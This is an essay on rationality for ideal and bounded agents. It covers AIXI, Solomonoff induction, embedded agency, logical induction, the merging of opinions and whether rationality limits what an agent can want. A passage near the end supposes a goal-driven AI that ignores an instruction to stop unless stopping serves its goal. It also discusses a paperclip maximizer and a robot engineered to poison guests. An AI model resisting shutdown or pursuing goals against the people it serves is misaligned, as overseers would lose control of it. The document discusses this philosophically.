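Truth tables cover only sentences built with words like "and", "or" and "not". Sentences such as "every guest has a drink that some other guest dislikes" require predicate logic, which also handles "every" and "some". An ideal agent would have to tell whether any such sentence follows from its beliefs. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every case, so the obstacle would remain even if P = NP. A computer can go through all possible proofs in order of length, and if the sentence follows, it will eventually find a proof. If the sentence does not follow, the search may continue forever, and there is no general test for when to stop. Cherniak was surprised to find no earlier discussion of whether an ideal agent would have to do what Church proved no algorithm can.

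Ideal learning runs into the same difficulty. Bayes's rule leaves the prior open, and in 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that was meant to suit any world with a computable pattern. Suppose that an agent's observations so far form a string x of 0s and 1s. Solomonoff considered every program that could have produced them, and gave shorter programs more weight:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

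The sum runs over all programs p whose output on a fixed universal computer U begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. It excludes programs that only add unused bits to the end of another program. A 20-bit program thus has 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit program. To predict the next symbol, the agent compares M for the two ways the string could continue. After a million 1s, it expects another 1, because "print 1 forever" is a shorter program than "print a million 1s and then a 0".

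No computer can calculate M. Suppose one could. Then we could write a program, call it Contrary, that repeatedly calculates M for both continuations of its output so far and prints whichever symbol M makes less likely. The values of M for the two continuations add up to no more than M for the string before them, so each new symbol at least halves the value of M. After n symbols, M is at most 2⁻ⁿ. But Contrary has some fixed length, say 1,000 bits, so M must be at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for its output at every step. After 1,001 symbols, M would have to be both at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰¹ and at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is impossible.

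If we replace M with a predictor that a computer *can* run, a version of Contrary does exist. At every step, it prints a symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. For every computable mind, there is therefore a perfectly regular world that it never learns to predict, although another computable mind could predict that world without error. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a single correct logic of induction.

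AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff's idea from prediction to action. At each step the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a numerical reward r. Hutter's rule for choosing the action at step k, when the agent's life ends at step m, is

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)).

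The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program q that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, would return exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. It therefore weights each possible course of events by how simply an environment could generate it. The square brackets contain the total reward from now on. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might do next, assuming the agent will choose the best action at each later step. The "arg max" selects the current action that leads to the highest result. Because the reward can be for anything, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong has used AIXI to argue that intelligence and goals can vary separately.

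AIXI needs weights like Solomonoff's, so no computer can run it. Hutter also described a computable version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps, so each decision takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps. With l = 138, about the length of 17 typed characters, the agent would face the same number of possibilities that proved too many for Cherniak's machine.

Whether AIXI is the right ideal is also debatable. Program lengths depend on the choice of the universal computer U, much as a text's length depends on its language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen U can make AIXI stick to an arbitrary policy, such as doing nothing, as long as that policy brings in a modest reward. A better choice of U would not make AIXI any easier to compute.

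To conclude that no *physical system* can do what AIXI does, one must also assume that no physical system can compute anything a computer cannot. Most physicists and computer scientists accept this, but it is an assumption about the laws of nature, not a theorem. Mark Hogarth and others have described spacetimes, consistent with the equations of general relativity, in which an observer could receive the result of an infinitely long computation after a finite time. Nobody has found evidence that a machine could exploit such a spacetime in the actual universe.

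### An agent inside the world it models

AIXI's formula places the agent outside its environment, with actions going in and observations coming out. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by the AI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares this to a person playing a video game, who can think about the whole game without being in it and whose brain nothing in the game can damage. A robot in a kitchen, by contrast, is made of the same kind of matter as the kitchen, is much smaller than the world it has to think about, and could have its memory destroyed by a falling shelf.

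An agent that is part of the world it models is too small to keep a complete record of that world. If 1,000 bits fully describe a toy world, and 100 of those bits are the agent's memory, the world has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states and the memory has 2¹⁰⁰, so each memory state must stand for 2⁹⁰⁰ world states on average. A complete model would also have to include the agent, its model, the model inside that model, and so on without end.

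An agent can partly avoid this problem, because a model does not have to list everything item by item. Some programs print their own complete text, so something can contain a full description of itself. If the other 900 bits of the toy world follow a simple rule, the agent might fit a description of everything into its 100 bits. However, it would be lucky to live in such a world. To predict every detail of tomorrow in advance, it would also have to work out everything the world will do, including all of the agent's own calculations, faster than the world does it.

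More speed would not always help. A robot that predicts whether it will serve gin or rum and then serves the other will always predict wrongly, even though an outside observer could predict its choice. AIXI has a related limitation. It considers only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so it gives no weight to any world that contains AIXI. It also cannot represent the possibility that a falling anvil could end its calculations, because observations never stop in any environment it considers.

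A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses leave out the truth loses the usual guarantee that evidence will lead it there. Suppose an agent is sure that a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favor of the first hypothesis, and each tail halves them. Starting from even odds, ten more heads than tails will make the agent more than 99.9% sure of the first hypothesis, and a later excess of tails will make it just as sure of the second. As the tosses continue, it will swing between the two forever, even though it follows Bayes's rule correctly at every step.

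Demski and Garrabrant also discuss an agent that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill by proving statements about its own program. If it could prove that it will take the five, then "if I take the ten, I get nothing" would count as true, because in standard logic any conditional with a false first half is true. The agent would then take the five, which makes the proof correct. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that some simple agents of this kind do find such a proof. People are not tempted to reason this way, but the example shows a gap in the definition of an ideal agent, which requires the agent to compare the consequences of all its possible actions. If an agent can deduce which action it will take, it is unclear what the consequences of the others are.

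### Beliefs that improve with thinking

An agent that is not logically omniscient still needs a way to be reasonable about what it has not worked out. Aaronson's 96% confidence that P ≠ NP is an example. If the usual axioms settle the question, the laws of probability require an agent who is certain of those axioms to assign either 100% or 0%. Yet Aaronson was sensible to be unsure, and to adjust his estimate by a point or two when somebody proved a related result.

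*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and four co-authors, gives a theory of this kind of uncertainty. It models an agent's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the ticket's price is the agent's confidence in the sentence. Suppose the ticket for a sentence costs 60 cents and the ticket for its denial costs 50 cents. A trader can sell one of each for $1.10 and will pay out exactly $1. Another trader might notice that every sentence of a certain form has so far proved true, and buy every ticket for a sentence of that form that costs less than a dollar. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss.

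"Logical Induction" proves that a computer can meet this condition. Its algorithm simulates a growing list of traders with limited budgets, and each day it looks for prices at which their combined trades would make almost no profit however the open questions turn out. The prices eventually settle, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. The agent also learns to recognize patterns before it can prove them. If a fast program generates a list of theorems, the prices approach $1 about as quickly as the program lists them, even when the proofs take far longer to find. The agent settles on 10% for each possible value of a digit of pi too far along to calculate, if no fast method can find a pattern in such digits.

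Logical induction is computable, unlike Solomonoff's prior, but it does not give any physical mind perfect beliefs. Its guarantees concern the long run and do not limit how long a given error can last. On any particular day its prices may be incoherent, and the algorithm is much too slow to be useful. It matters here because it defines precisely what it means to reason well without logical omniscience, and shows that something computable can do so.

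### The best program for a given machine

Other theorists judge an agent by what its hardware allows. Doyle describes a bounded agent as one that considers only some of its actions and some of their consequences. The agent must then decide how much to consider, which itself takes thought. Cherniak notes that an agent that always investigated whether an investigation was worthwhile would never begin. He suggests that people avoid this regress because natural selection has made them start certain inquiries automatically.

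Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoid the regress by assessing the agent from outside. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they define the best program l* for a machine M as

l* = arg max_l V(l, M, E, U),

where l ranges over the programs that M can run, and V is the average success of program l on that machine, in a set of environments E, as measured by a utility function U. The program does not have to calculate any of this itself. It only has to do better than, or as well as, every other program the machine could have run.

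One of their examples is a machine that sorts mail on a conveyor belt. Suppose it can run a careful program that takes two seconds per letter and is right 99% of the time, or a quick one that takes one second and is right 90% of the time. If a letter arrives every second and the machine misses any that arrive while it is busy, the careful program sorts about 50 of every 100 letters correctly, and the quick one sorts 90. The careful program is better if the belt runs at half the speed or the machine runs twice as fast. An ideally rational agent would read every address correctly at once, but that doesn't help anyone choose between the two programs.

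Some physical system must meet the standard of bounded optimality, because a machine with b bits of memory can hold at most 2ᵇ different programs, and in any finite collection at least one has the highest score. But the standard can be very undemanding. The best possible program for a thermostat's circuits may only switch the heating on and off. The best program may also be impossible to find. Trying every program of 138 bits would again be too much for Cherniak's computer, and most useful programs are far longer. A bounded-optimal mind is therefore physically possible, but a complex one may be impossible to build except by luck.

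Russell and Subramanian proposed a looser condition that designers are more likely to meet. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if, for some fixed factor k, the program on a machine k times faster does at least as well as the best program on the original machine in all sufficiently hard environments. If k is 3, a computer three times as fast is enough to make up for the designers' imperfect choice of program in those environments.

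### Whether an unattainable ideal can be a standard

*Coherence as an Ideal of Rationality* (1996), by the philosopher Lyle Zynda, argues that an unattainable ideal can still guide us, provided there is a way to tell which of two imperfect agents is closer to it. This is a reply to the objection that, if no physical mind can be ideally rational, it may seem unfair to call a mind irrational for falling short, since people generally accept that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. Julia Staffel develops Zynda's reply in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), where she measures how far an agent's degrees of confidence are from the nearest coherent ones and asks what an agent gains by reducing the distance.

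Someone who is 70% sure of rain and 40% sure of no rain, and who treats these numbers as fair prices for bets that pay $1, will pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly $1. She loses 10 cents whatever the weather. If her second figure were 31%, she would lose only 1 cent. Her accuracy can improve too. A common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared differences between her confidence in each claim and its truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

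| Confidence in rain, no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.40 | 0.250 | 0.850 |
| 0.675, 0.375 | 0.246 | 0.846 |
| 0.65, 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |
| 0.70, 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.980 |

The nearest coherent pair is 0.65 and 0.35, which is more accurate than her original pair whether or not it rains. Moving only halfway there also improves her accuracy in both cases, so she benefits from approaching the ideal even if she never reaches it. But 0.70 and 0.30 are also coherent, and if it stays dry, they are less accurate than her original pair. Whether an agent benefits from becoming more coherent can therefore depend on how it does so.

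A harder objection is that copying one feature of an ideal agent can be a mistake for an agent that lacks the others. The robot served water because it could not work out the safe menu. Serving a plausible guess would have been closer to ideal behavior, but it might have killed somebody. Staffel's results concern the benefits of more coherent confidence, and do not show that an agent with little time should use it to become more coherent.

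A limited agent may sometimes even be right to hold inconsistent beliefs. Cherniak discusses the preface paradox, in which a person believes each of a great many claims and also believes that at least one of them is false. The philosopher Keith Lehrer advised against accepting the last belief because it makes the whole set inconsistent. Cherniak replies that anyone with a vast and imperfectly organized memory probably has inconsistent beliefs already, so she loses very little by adding one that is almost certainly true. The paradox is less troubling for degrees of confidence. Someone who is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 independent claims can coherently be 63% sure that at least one is false. But working out coherent degrees of confidence for millions of connected claims would take too much computation, which is the same problem that made perfect consistency unattainable.

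### Which physical minds qualify

A mind with few beliefs would need less computation to keep them consistent. A truth table for 20 basic propositions has about a million lines. An ordinary computer can check that many in well under a second, so a robot with only those basic propositions could be perfectly consistent within its small language. Cherniak doubts that a system below a certain size can have beliefs at all (nobody could have only the belief that 2 + 2 = 4), but 20 propositions about drinks might be enough for a simple mind. A physical system can therefore be coherent within a restricted set of beliefs and preferences.

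An ideally rational agent must be able to handle any question that its beliefs settle and any evidence it might meet. Neither limiting its vocabulary nor running it on a faster machine is enough to make this possible. If no physical system can compute anything that a computer can't, then no physically possible mind is ideally rational. To apply a proof about all ideally rational agents to a real system, one would then have to show that its conclusion also holds for agents that only come close to ideal rationality.

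Some physically possible minds are rational by the standard of bounded rationality, because every finite machine has a best program for a given task and set of environments. Most programs are not the best for their machines, so many physically possible minds fail this standard too. Those that meet it may differ greatly, since changing the hardware, environments or goals can change which program is best.

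## If some possible mind rejects every argument, is nothing objectively valid?

A machine that refuses the conclusion about the copper wire can still count as a mind, provided it reasons normally about other things. A similar machine seems possible for any argument, including the best proofs in mathematics. Yudkowsky's essay on Read the Sequences describes people who find this alarming. They fear that if some mind would never accept that the sky is blue, whatever anyone told it, then "the sky is blue" is only an arbitrary opinion. Their reasoning runs:

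1. An argument is objectively valid only if every possible mind would accept it.
2. For every argument, some possible mind would not accept it.
3. So no argument is objectively valid.

Yudkowsky agrees that for any argument, some physically possible mind would reject it, but he denies that an argument must convince every such mind to be valid.

The claim that some possible mind rejects every argument requires only that each argument be rejected by some possible mind, and it can be a different mind for each argument. On Cherniak's view, something that rejected every argument would hardly be a mind, because no conclusion could ever guide what it did. Yudkowsky gives two arguments that the dissenting minds exist, one much stronger than the other.

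### Counting minds

The weaker argument is about the minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, of which there are about 2^1,000,000,000,000. A claim about all of these minds is false if it fails for even one, so it has "two to the trillionth chances to be false". A claim that at least one of them has some property has just as many chances to be true. It seems to follow that, however convincing we find an argument, at least one possible mind rejects it.

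This reasoning would work if each mind's chance of accepting an argument were independent of the others'. If each mind had a 99.9999% chance of accepting it, the probability that 100 million minds would all accept it would be only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and 100 million is far smaller than two to the trillionth.

But minds can share a property for a common reason. Every mind specified in bits is a program, and no program computes an uncomputable function such as Solomonoff's M. So "no mind computes M" holds for all these minds, although it had as many chances to be false as any other claim about all of them. The reasoning also fails in the other direction, because "at least one mind computes M" had two to the trillionth chances to be true and is false.

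Someone who thinks that all minds must accept a certain argument will say that something about having a mind guarantees acceptance. The number of possible minds supports only a presumption against believing a claim about all minds without a special reason, so it does not answer someone who offers such a reason.

Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* argues more cautiously that a billion yes-or-no design choices would give at least 2^1,000,000,000 different minds, which makes a claim about every possible AI much more dubious than a claim about at least one. But the number of designs matters only if the choices affect the property in question. For example, a building with a billion light switches has as many possible settings, and none of them changes its height.

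### Altering a mind

Yudkowsky's stronger argument describes how to construct a dissenter, so it does not depend on how many minds there are:

1. A mind's assent to an argument is a physical event.
2. For any physical system that responds to an input in one way, there could be another that responds to the same input differently.
3. So for any argument, and any mind that assents to it, there could be a very similar mind that does not.

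Yudkowsky's essay illustrates this with a machine that has an extra component, which makes it reject what it would otherwise accept. The component is a little gray man who climbs out of a trapdoor below the transistor at the right moment and changes its output. For an argument to convince every physical mind, a little blue woman whom nobody built into the machine would have to appear from nowhere and strangle the gray man. Nothing behind the program can overrule it, but Yudkowsky suspects that people who believe in such arguments imagine a ghost in the machine, with a core of reasonableness that can read the program and reject its instructions.

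If the gray man changed only the signal, the machine might still believe the conclusion, but the designer could instead have him block only that conclusion. The construction therefore works for physically possible minds.

The gray man always turns one physical system into another, but he may turn a rational mind into an irrational one, so the example does not show that any *rational* mind dissents. A machine that believes both premises about the wire, has them both in view and still denies the conclusion is incoherent. Similarly, swapping two numbers in an ascending list always produces another list, but the new list may not be ascending. The swap therefore cannot show that some ascending list fails to start with its smallest number.

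To show that a rational mind could reject an argument, one has to alter the mind without breaking any rule of rationality. This is sometimes possible. For example, a different prior can change a mind's forecast about a barrel of balls without making the mind less coherent.

### The tortoise and the creationist

Many readers thought Yudkowsky was talking only about morality. Hallquist (2013), in *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, reports an exchange with a reader who largely agreed with Yudkowsky but thought that mathematics and science obviously contain arguments that would compel everyone. Hallquist replies that the reasoning applies to every subject, and describes some minds that would resist mathematical and scientific arguments.

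One such mind does not use modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B". In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the mathematician Lewis Carroll imagined a similar character, a tortoise that grants two premises from Euclid: (A) things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) the two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing. The tortoise does not accept the conclusion, (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant a further premise, (C) that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z. Achilles then adds (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the exchange keeps repeating. Some months later, by the tortoise's count, they have written down a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

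*Created Already In Motion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains that the tortoise lacks a process that adds Y to its beliefs when it already believes X and "if X, then Y". A mind needs such a process, and no extra belief can replace it. A rock would never conclude anything, no matter how many premises were written on it. A commenter objected that the process would need a further process to trigger it, and that one would need another. Someone replied that the process simply runs, without having to consult any instructions.

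Another commenter made a better objection, that having to start somewhere does not mean one has started in the right place. Yudkowsky's account explains why nobody can argue the tortoise into using modus ponens, but not why the tortoise is wrong. Explaining that requires a definition of validity that does not depend on persuasion. Logicians call an argument valid if there is no possible case in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. Modus ponens meets this definition because, of the four combinations of true and false for A and B, only one makes both "if A, then B" and "A" true, and B is also true in that one.

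The tortoise could refuse to follow this check, and anyone who does follow it is already using logic, so the check does not prove modus ponens without assuming any logic. But by definition, an argument's validity does not depend on who accepts it, so the tortoise's refusal is no evidence that modus ponens is invalid.

Hallquist's other examples concern science. A counter-inductive mind thinks that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Yudkowsky joked that such minds, asked why they kept using a method that never worked, would answer that it had never worked before. Hallquist accepts that counter-inductive minds would be unlikely to evolve, or to last long if somebody programmed them. It is easier to imagine a mind that copes well with the world in general but that no evidence could move on one question, such as the age of the Earth.

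Hallquist used to find the idea of an unpersuadable creationist disturbing, but no longer does, because the Earth has a definite age whether or not every possible mind can learn it. By the same reasoning, a mind that no moral argument could persuade would not show that morality is a matter of opinion. This answers one argument against objective morality but gives no reason to believe in it.

One reader doubted that evidence could bear on moral beliefs. Another replied that if you learn that a child is hiding in a barrel, you should become much more confident that you ought not to shoot at the barrel. This reply assumes that harming children is wrong. Its defender accepted this, but pointed out that learning about the world also depends on prior assumptions. A skeptic can still ask whether the moral assumptions are as well supported as the factual ones.

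### Compelling to whom?

Several people thought that Hallquist had misunderstood his opponents. Someone who calls a proof compelling means that it would convince anyone sane and intelligent enough to follow it, not that it would convince a madman or a pocket calculator. One commenter argued that the evidence for relativity and quantum mechanics is universally compelling in this sense. But no argument would compel a sane and intelligent paperclip maximizer, an imaginary agent whose only final goal is to make paperclips, to value life or beauty.

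Another commenter suspected circular reasoning. If "sane" means "uses modus ponens and learns from experience", then by definition all sane minds accept arguments that rely on these things. One could make a liking for ice cream universal among minds in the same way, by counting only things that like ice cream as minds.

To avoid circularity, we need a standard of sanity that doesn't mention the arguments in question. One proposal was that a sane mind tends to reach true conclusions from many kinds of evidence. Another was that a sane mind has to function in a moderately complex environment. If a mind wants to live, knows that a drink would kill it and concludes that it should therefore drink it, it will soon die.

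Survival is a loose standard, though. A mind could survive if it rejected modus ponens only rarely, or only where its mistakes did no harm, and people sometimes benefit from ignoring good arguments. How well a mind functions also depends on its world. As one commenter noted, a counter-inductive mind would do well in a counter-inductive world.

Coherence is a stricter standard, and it also avoids the circle, since the laws of probability can be stated without reference to any particular argument. A coherent mind that is certain of a valid argument's premises is certain of its conclusion. If it is 95% sure of each of two premises, it must be at least 90% sure of the conclusion, because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. Valid deductive arguments are therefore compelling to all coherent minds in this sense, although a physical mind can be coherent only within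 limits. Coherent minds have more freedom when the evidence falls short of proof.

### Four coherent minds and a barrel

Yudkowsky describes two minds that see four red balls and one white ball drawn from a barrel. One gives a probability of 5/7 that the next ball will be red, the other gives 2/7, and both are coherent. The lower figure is reasonable for someone who knows that the barrel began with six red and six white balls and that drawn balls aren't put back, since two of the remaining seven are red.

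A person can also be unsure how the barrel was prepared. Yudkowsky's *Priors as Mathematical Objects* includes a barrel that started with five balls of each color. A commenter points out that someone who considered this one of three possibilities could rule it out upon seeing a sixth red ball.

Suppose instead that someone replaces each ball after drawing it, so that the draws can continue forever, and that 80% of them turn out red. Four minds watch, and each uses a different rule to forecast the next draw:

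- The Laplacian uses Laplace's rule, (reds + 1)/(draws + 2).
- The pessimist uses the same rule, but as though it had already seen 1 red ball and 13 white ones, which gives (reds + 2)/(draws + 16).
- The contrarian is counter-inductive. It counts the white balls where the Laplacian counts the red ones, which gives (whites + 1)/(draws + 2).
- The dogmatist is certain that every draw has a 2/7 chance of being red, whatever came before.

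The table shows the probability that each mind gives to red on the next draw.

| Draws so far | Laplacian | Pessimist | Contrarian | Dogmatist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 5 (4 red) | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 100 (80 red) | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 (800 red) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

After five draws, three of the minds answer 2/7, but only the pessimist agrees with the Laplacian after that. The dogmatist resembles a mind in another of Yudkowsky's examples, which Hallquist quotes. That mind knows that a monkey filled a barrel with ten balls, each of which independently had a 1/4 chance of being red. After three red balls in a row, with none put back, it still gives red a probability of 1/4 on the fourth draw.

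The contrarian is coherent too. Any rule that gives a probability for the next draw after every possible history also fixes a probability for every longer sequence, by multiplication. For four reds followed by a white, the contrarian's probability is

1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 5/6 = 1/144.

If it starts with these probabilities and revises them by Bayes's rule, it gets exactly the forecasts in the table. In effect, it is certain that reds and whites will balance out in the long run. It agreed with the Laplacian about the first ball, but their forecasts diverged as they saw the same evidence.

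The Laplacian gives the same sequence a probability of 1/30, so the first five draws favor the Laplacian's rule over the contrarian's by almost 5 to 1. The contrarian cannot use this evidence because it gives the Laplacian's rule no weight. A mind that began 99% sure of the contrarian's rule and 1% sure of the Laplacian's would be practically certain of the Laplacian's rule after 80 reds in 100 draws.

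### When coherent believers come to agree

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when this kind of agreement is guaranteed. Let P and Q be the probabilities that two agents give to everything that might happen in an endless series of observations. After n observations, the distance between them is

dₙ = sup |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)|,

where x₁ to xₙ are the observations so far, and "sup" picks out the largest gap between the agents' probabilities for any event A. These events include claims about the whole future as well as the next observation. If dₙ is 0.01, there is nothing on which the agents differ by more than one percentage point.

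Nielsen and Stewart state the conditions in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Both agents see the same evidence and revise their probabilities by Bayes's rule. The evidence keeps accumulating and would eventually settle every question at issue. P must also be absolutely continuous with respect to Q, which means that P assigns probability 0 to everything to which Q assigns probability 0. Under these conditions, the first agent assigns probability 1 to dₙ shrinking to 0. If Q is also absolutely continuous with respect to P, both agents do.

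Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, explain absolute continuity as agreement about which events are possible. Two agents' opinions can merge even if one gives an event a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, but they may not merge if one gives it 0.000001 and the other gives it 0.

The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* tracks the ratio between the probabilities that the two agents gave to the observations so far. When absolute continuity holds, this ratio converges to a positive number. New observations then stop favoring one agent over the other because the agents' forecasts have become nearly the same.

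The Laplacian and the pessimist meet the condition in both directions, but the Laplacian and the contrarian meet it in neither. The contrarian is certain that exactly half the balls will be red in the long run, while the Laplacian spreads its probability evenly over all proportions and so gives that outcome probability 0.

The mind that was 99% sure of the contrarian's rule is an in-between case. It rules out nothing that the Laplacian considers possible, so the Laplacian is certain they will come to agree. But this mind is 99% sure they won't, because it expects reds and whites to balance, and the Laplacian will never believe the balance is exact.

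Agreement can also take a long time. QuantEcon simulates a skeptic who starts with a 1/9 probability of heads on the next toss of a coin and an optimist who starts with 8/9. In one run, with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their forecasts for the next toss differed by only about one percentage point after 600 tosses. But their probabilities for some claim about the long-run share of heads still differed by 23 percentage points (dₙ = 0.23). Strictly, the theorem does not cover this run, because both agents gave probability 0 to a long-run share of exactly 65%, so their certainty that they would agree did not guarantee that they would. Their beliefs do converge in such cases, but a different theorem is needed to prove it.

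Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity. An agent's prior would have to be absolutely continuous with respect to some other prior, and it is hard to say whose. An agent also can't satisfy everyone by giving every possibility a positive probability. At most ten long-run proportions of red balls can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so nearly all of the infinitely many proportions between 0 and 1 must have probability 0.

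When evidence is limited, coherent agents' opinions can move further apart even if each agent's view is entirely reasonable. Nielsen and Stewart give the example of two experts on an election with four candidates. In the table, Adams and Baker belong to one party, and Cole and Dunn to the other.

| | Adams | Baker | Cole | Dunn | Adams's party wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1, before | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
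| Expert 2, before | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 7/12 |
| Expert 1, after | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Expert 2, after | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Both experts learn that Adams and Cole have won their primaries. The first had thought Adams was the weakest candidate and the second the strongest, so the news makes the first more pessimistic about the party's chances and the second more optimistic.

Psychologists have seen people's views diverge in a similar way. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same conflicting studies of whether it deters crime, and both sides became more convinced of their original views. Some psychologists concluded that no sensible way of using evidence could produce this result. The election example shows that coherent agents can respond this way, though the people in the experiment may not have been coherent.

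Coherent reasoners therefore agree about what follows from certainties they share, but they can disagree about what to expect from a barrel of balls. Anyone who thinks the contrarian ought to learn from 800 red balls must appeal to a standard for priors, and so to substantive rationality. The contrarian's dissent does not rule out such a standard, just as the tortoise's refusal does not show that modus ponens is invalid.

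### Is a rational AI a persuadable one?

Even agents who agree about all the facts may want different things. One of Hallquist's commenters mentioned Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that if two agents have the same prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal, even if the agents have seen different evidence. The commenter added that nothing similar holds for instrumental rationality. Another commenter asked why people expect all rational agents to share a prior but allow each to have its own utility function.

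The question matters to Yudkowsky because some people hope that any sufficiently advanced AI would discover the true morality without anyone having to program it. A commenter defended a more modest version of this hope with three premises:

- Many possible minds are both rational and open to persuasion.
- AI researchers are trying to build minds of this kind.
- A rational mind could work out what is moral, or an argument could persuade it.

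He complained that critics kept attacking the claim that such minds exist, although the claim about morality was much more doubtful. He could defend the hope without saying that every possible mind would listen.

An opponent replied that a rational agent is not necessarily persuadable about values, because a goal is not a claim about the facts. A programmer with a method for working out which actions lead to which outcomes can use it to build an agent that pursues any outcome. If somebody tells the agent to stop, it will have no reason to comply unless stopping helps bring about that outcome. On this view, a paperclip maximizer could know what is moral without caring about it.

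Others doubted that the agent would really know what is moral. It could predict which actions people call moral, but they took "moral" to mean what one ought to do. In their view, an agent that saw no reason to act morally would not have understood the word.

*Created Already In Motion* suggests why even a sincere moral belief might not lead to action. Yudkowsky uses the invented word "fuzzle" for actions that a mind ought to take. A mind might believe that a toddler is on a train track and that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, and still do nothing. It also needs a process that turns beliefs about what is fuzzle into action, just as the tortoise needs a process that draws conclusions. Without that process, adding the belief that it is fuzzle to do fuzzle things would not help.

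The defender of persuadable AI answered that we don't normally call people rational if they reject good arguments that don't suit them. He added that an agent that pursued an arbitrary goal no matter what would strike most people as obsessive. His opponent accused him of using "rational" in two senses, sometimes for "effective" and sometimes for "like a human". The defender also pointed out that some agents could value rationality for its own sake. His opponent replied that one might persuade even these agents that killing is evil without persuading them not to kill.

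Much of this dispute comes from using one word for different standards. The robot bartender that wants to poison its guests can be both coherent and instrumentally rational. Someone could make it from a robot that wants to keep its guests safe by swapping the utilities that robot assigns to serving them a good drink and to poisoning them. Unlike the gray man's interference with the argument about the wire, this swap makes the robot no less rational by either standard, and the robot need not be persuaded by any argument against poisoning people.

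Showing that someone could build the altered robot does not settle whether it is substantively rational. Someone who believes that reasons against poisoning apply to an agent whatever it wants can accept that the robot is physically possible and still say that it is making a mistake.

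## Does being rational limit what an agent can want?

The classic argument that rationality does not limit what an agent can want comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that a belief can be contrary to reason because it represents the world and may misrepresent it. He holds that a desire, which he calls a "passion", represents nothing and so cannot be contrary to reason in this way. On his view, being angry no more represents something than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does.

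Hume therefore allows only two senses in which a desire can be unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as when somebody fears a burglar who isn't there, or the person may choose means that will not achieve the end. Even then, Hume adds, the judgement is at fault, not the desire. Someone who makes neither mistake could prefer the end of the world to a scratch on his finger, or prefer what he admits is less good for him, without being unreasonable.

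Hume also argues that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer because he wants to pay what he owes, and he uses arithmetic only to work out the amount. Hume thinks that only a desire can oppose a desire, and therefore that what people describe as reason defeating passion is usually a calm desire, such as kindness to children, defeating a violent one.

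Someone can accept most of this and still think circular preferences are irrational. On this amended Humean view, an agent's desires can be irrational if they fit badly with one another or with its beliefs, but no final goal is irrational by itself. This is consistent with expected utility theory, whose conditions do not restrict which outcomes an agent ranks highest.

### Pain on a Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argues that some desires are irrational in themselves. He replies to Hume that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, so a desire can be at fault without being false. It is at fault if nothing about its object is worth wanting. Parfit uses "irrational" broadly, to mean "open to rational criticism", but he does not count most strange desires as irrational. He sees nothing irrational in loving cold showers or hating the squeak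 of chalk, and he calls a wish for parsley on the moon, an example from Thomas Nagel, an excellent whim.

His best-known example of a desire that fails is Future-Tuesday-Indifference. A man with this attitude cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. He would therefore choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one on Wednesday, even though he will mind the pain as much as anyone would when Tuesday comes. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar.

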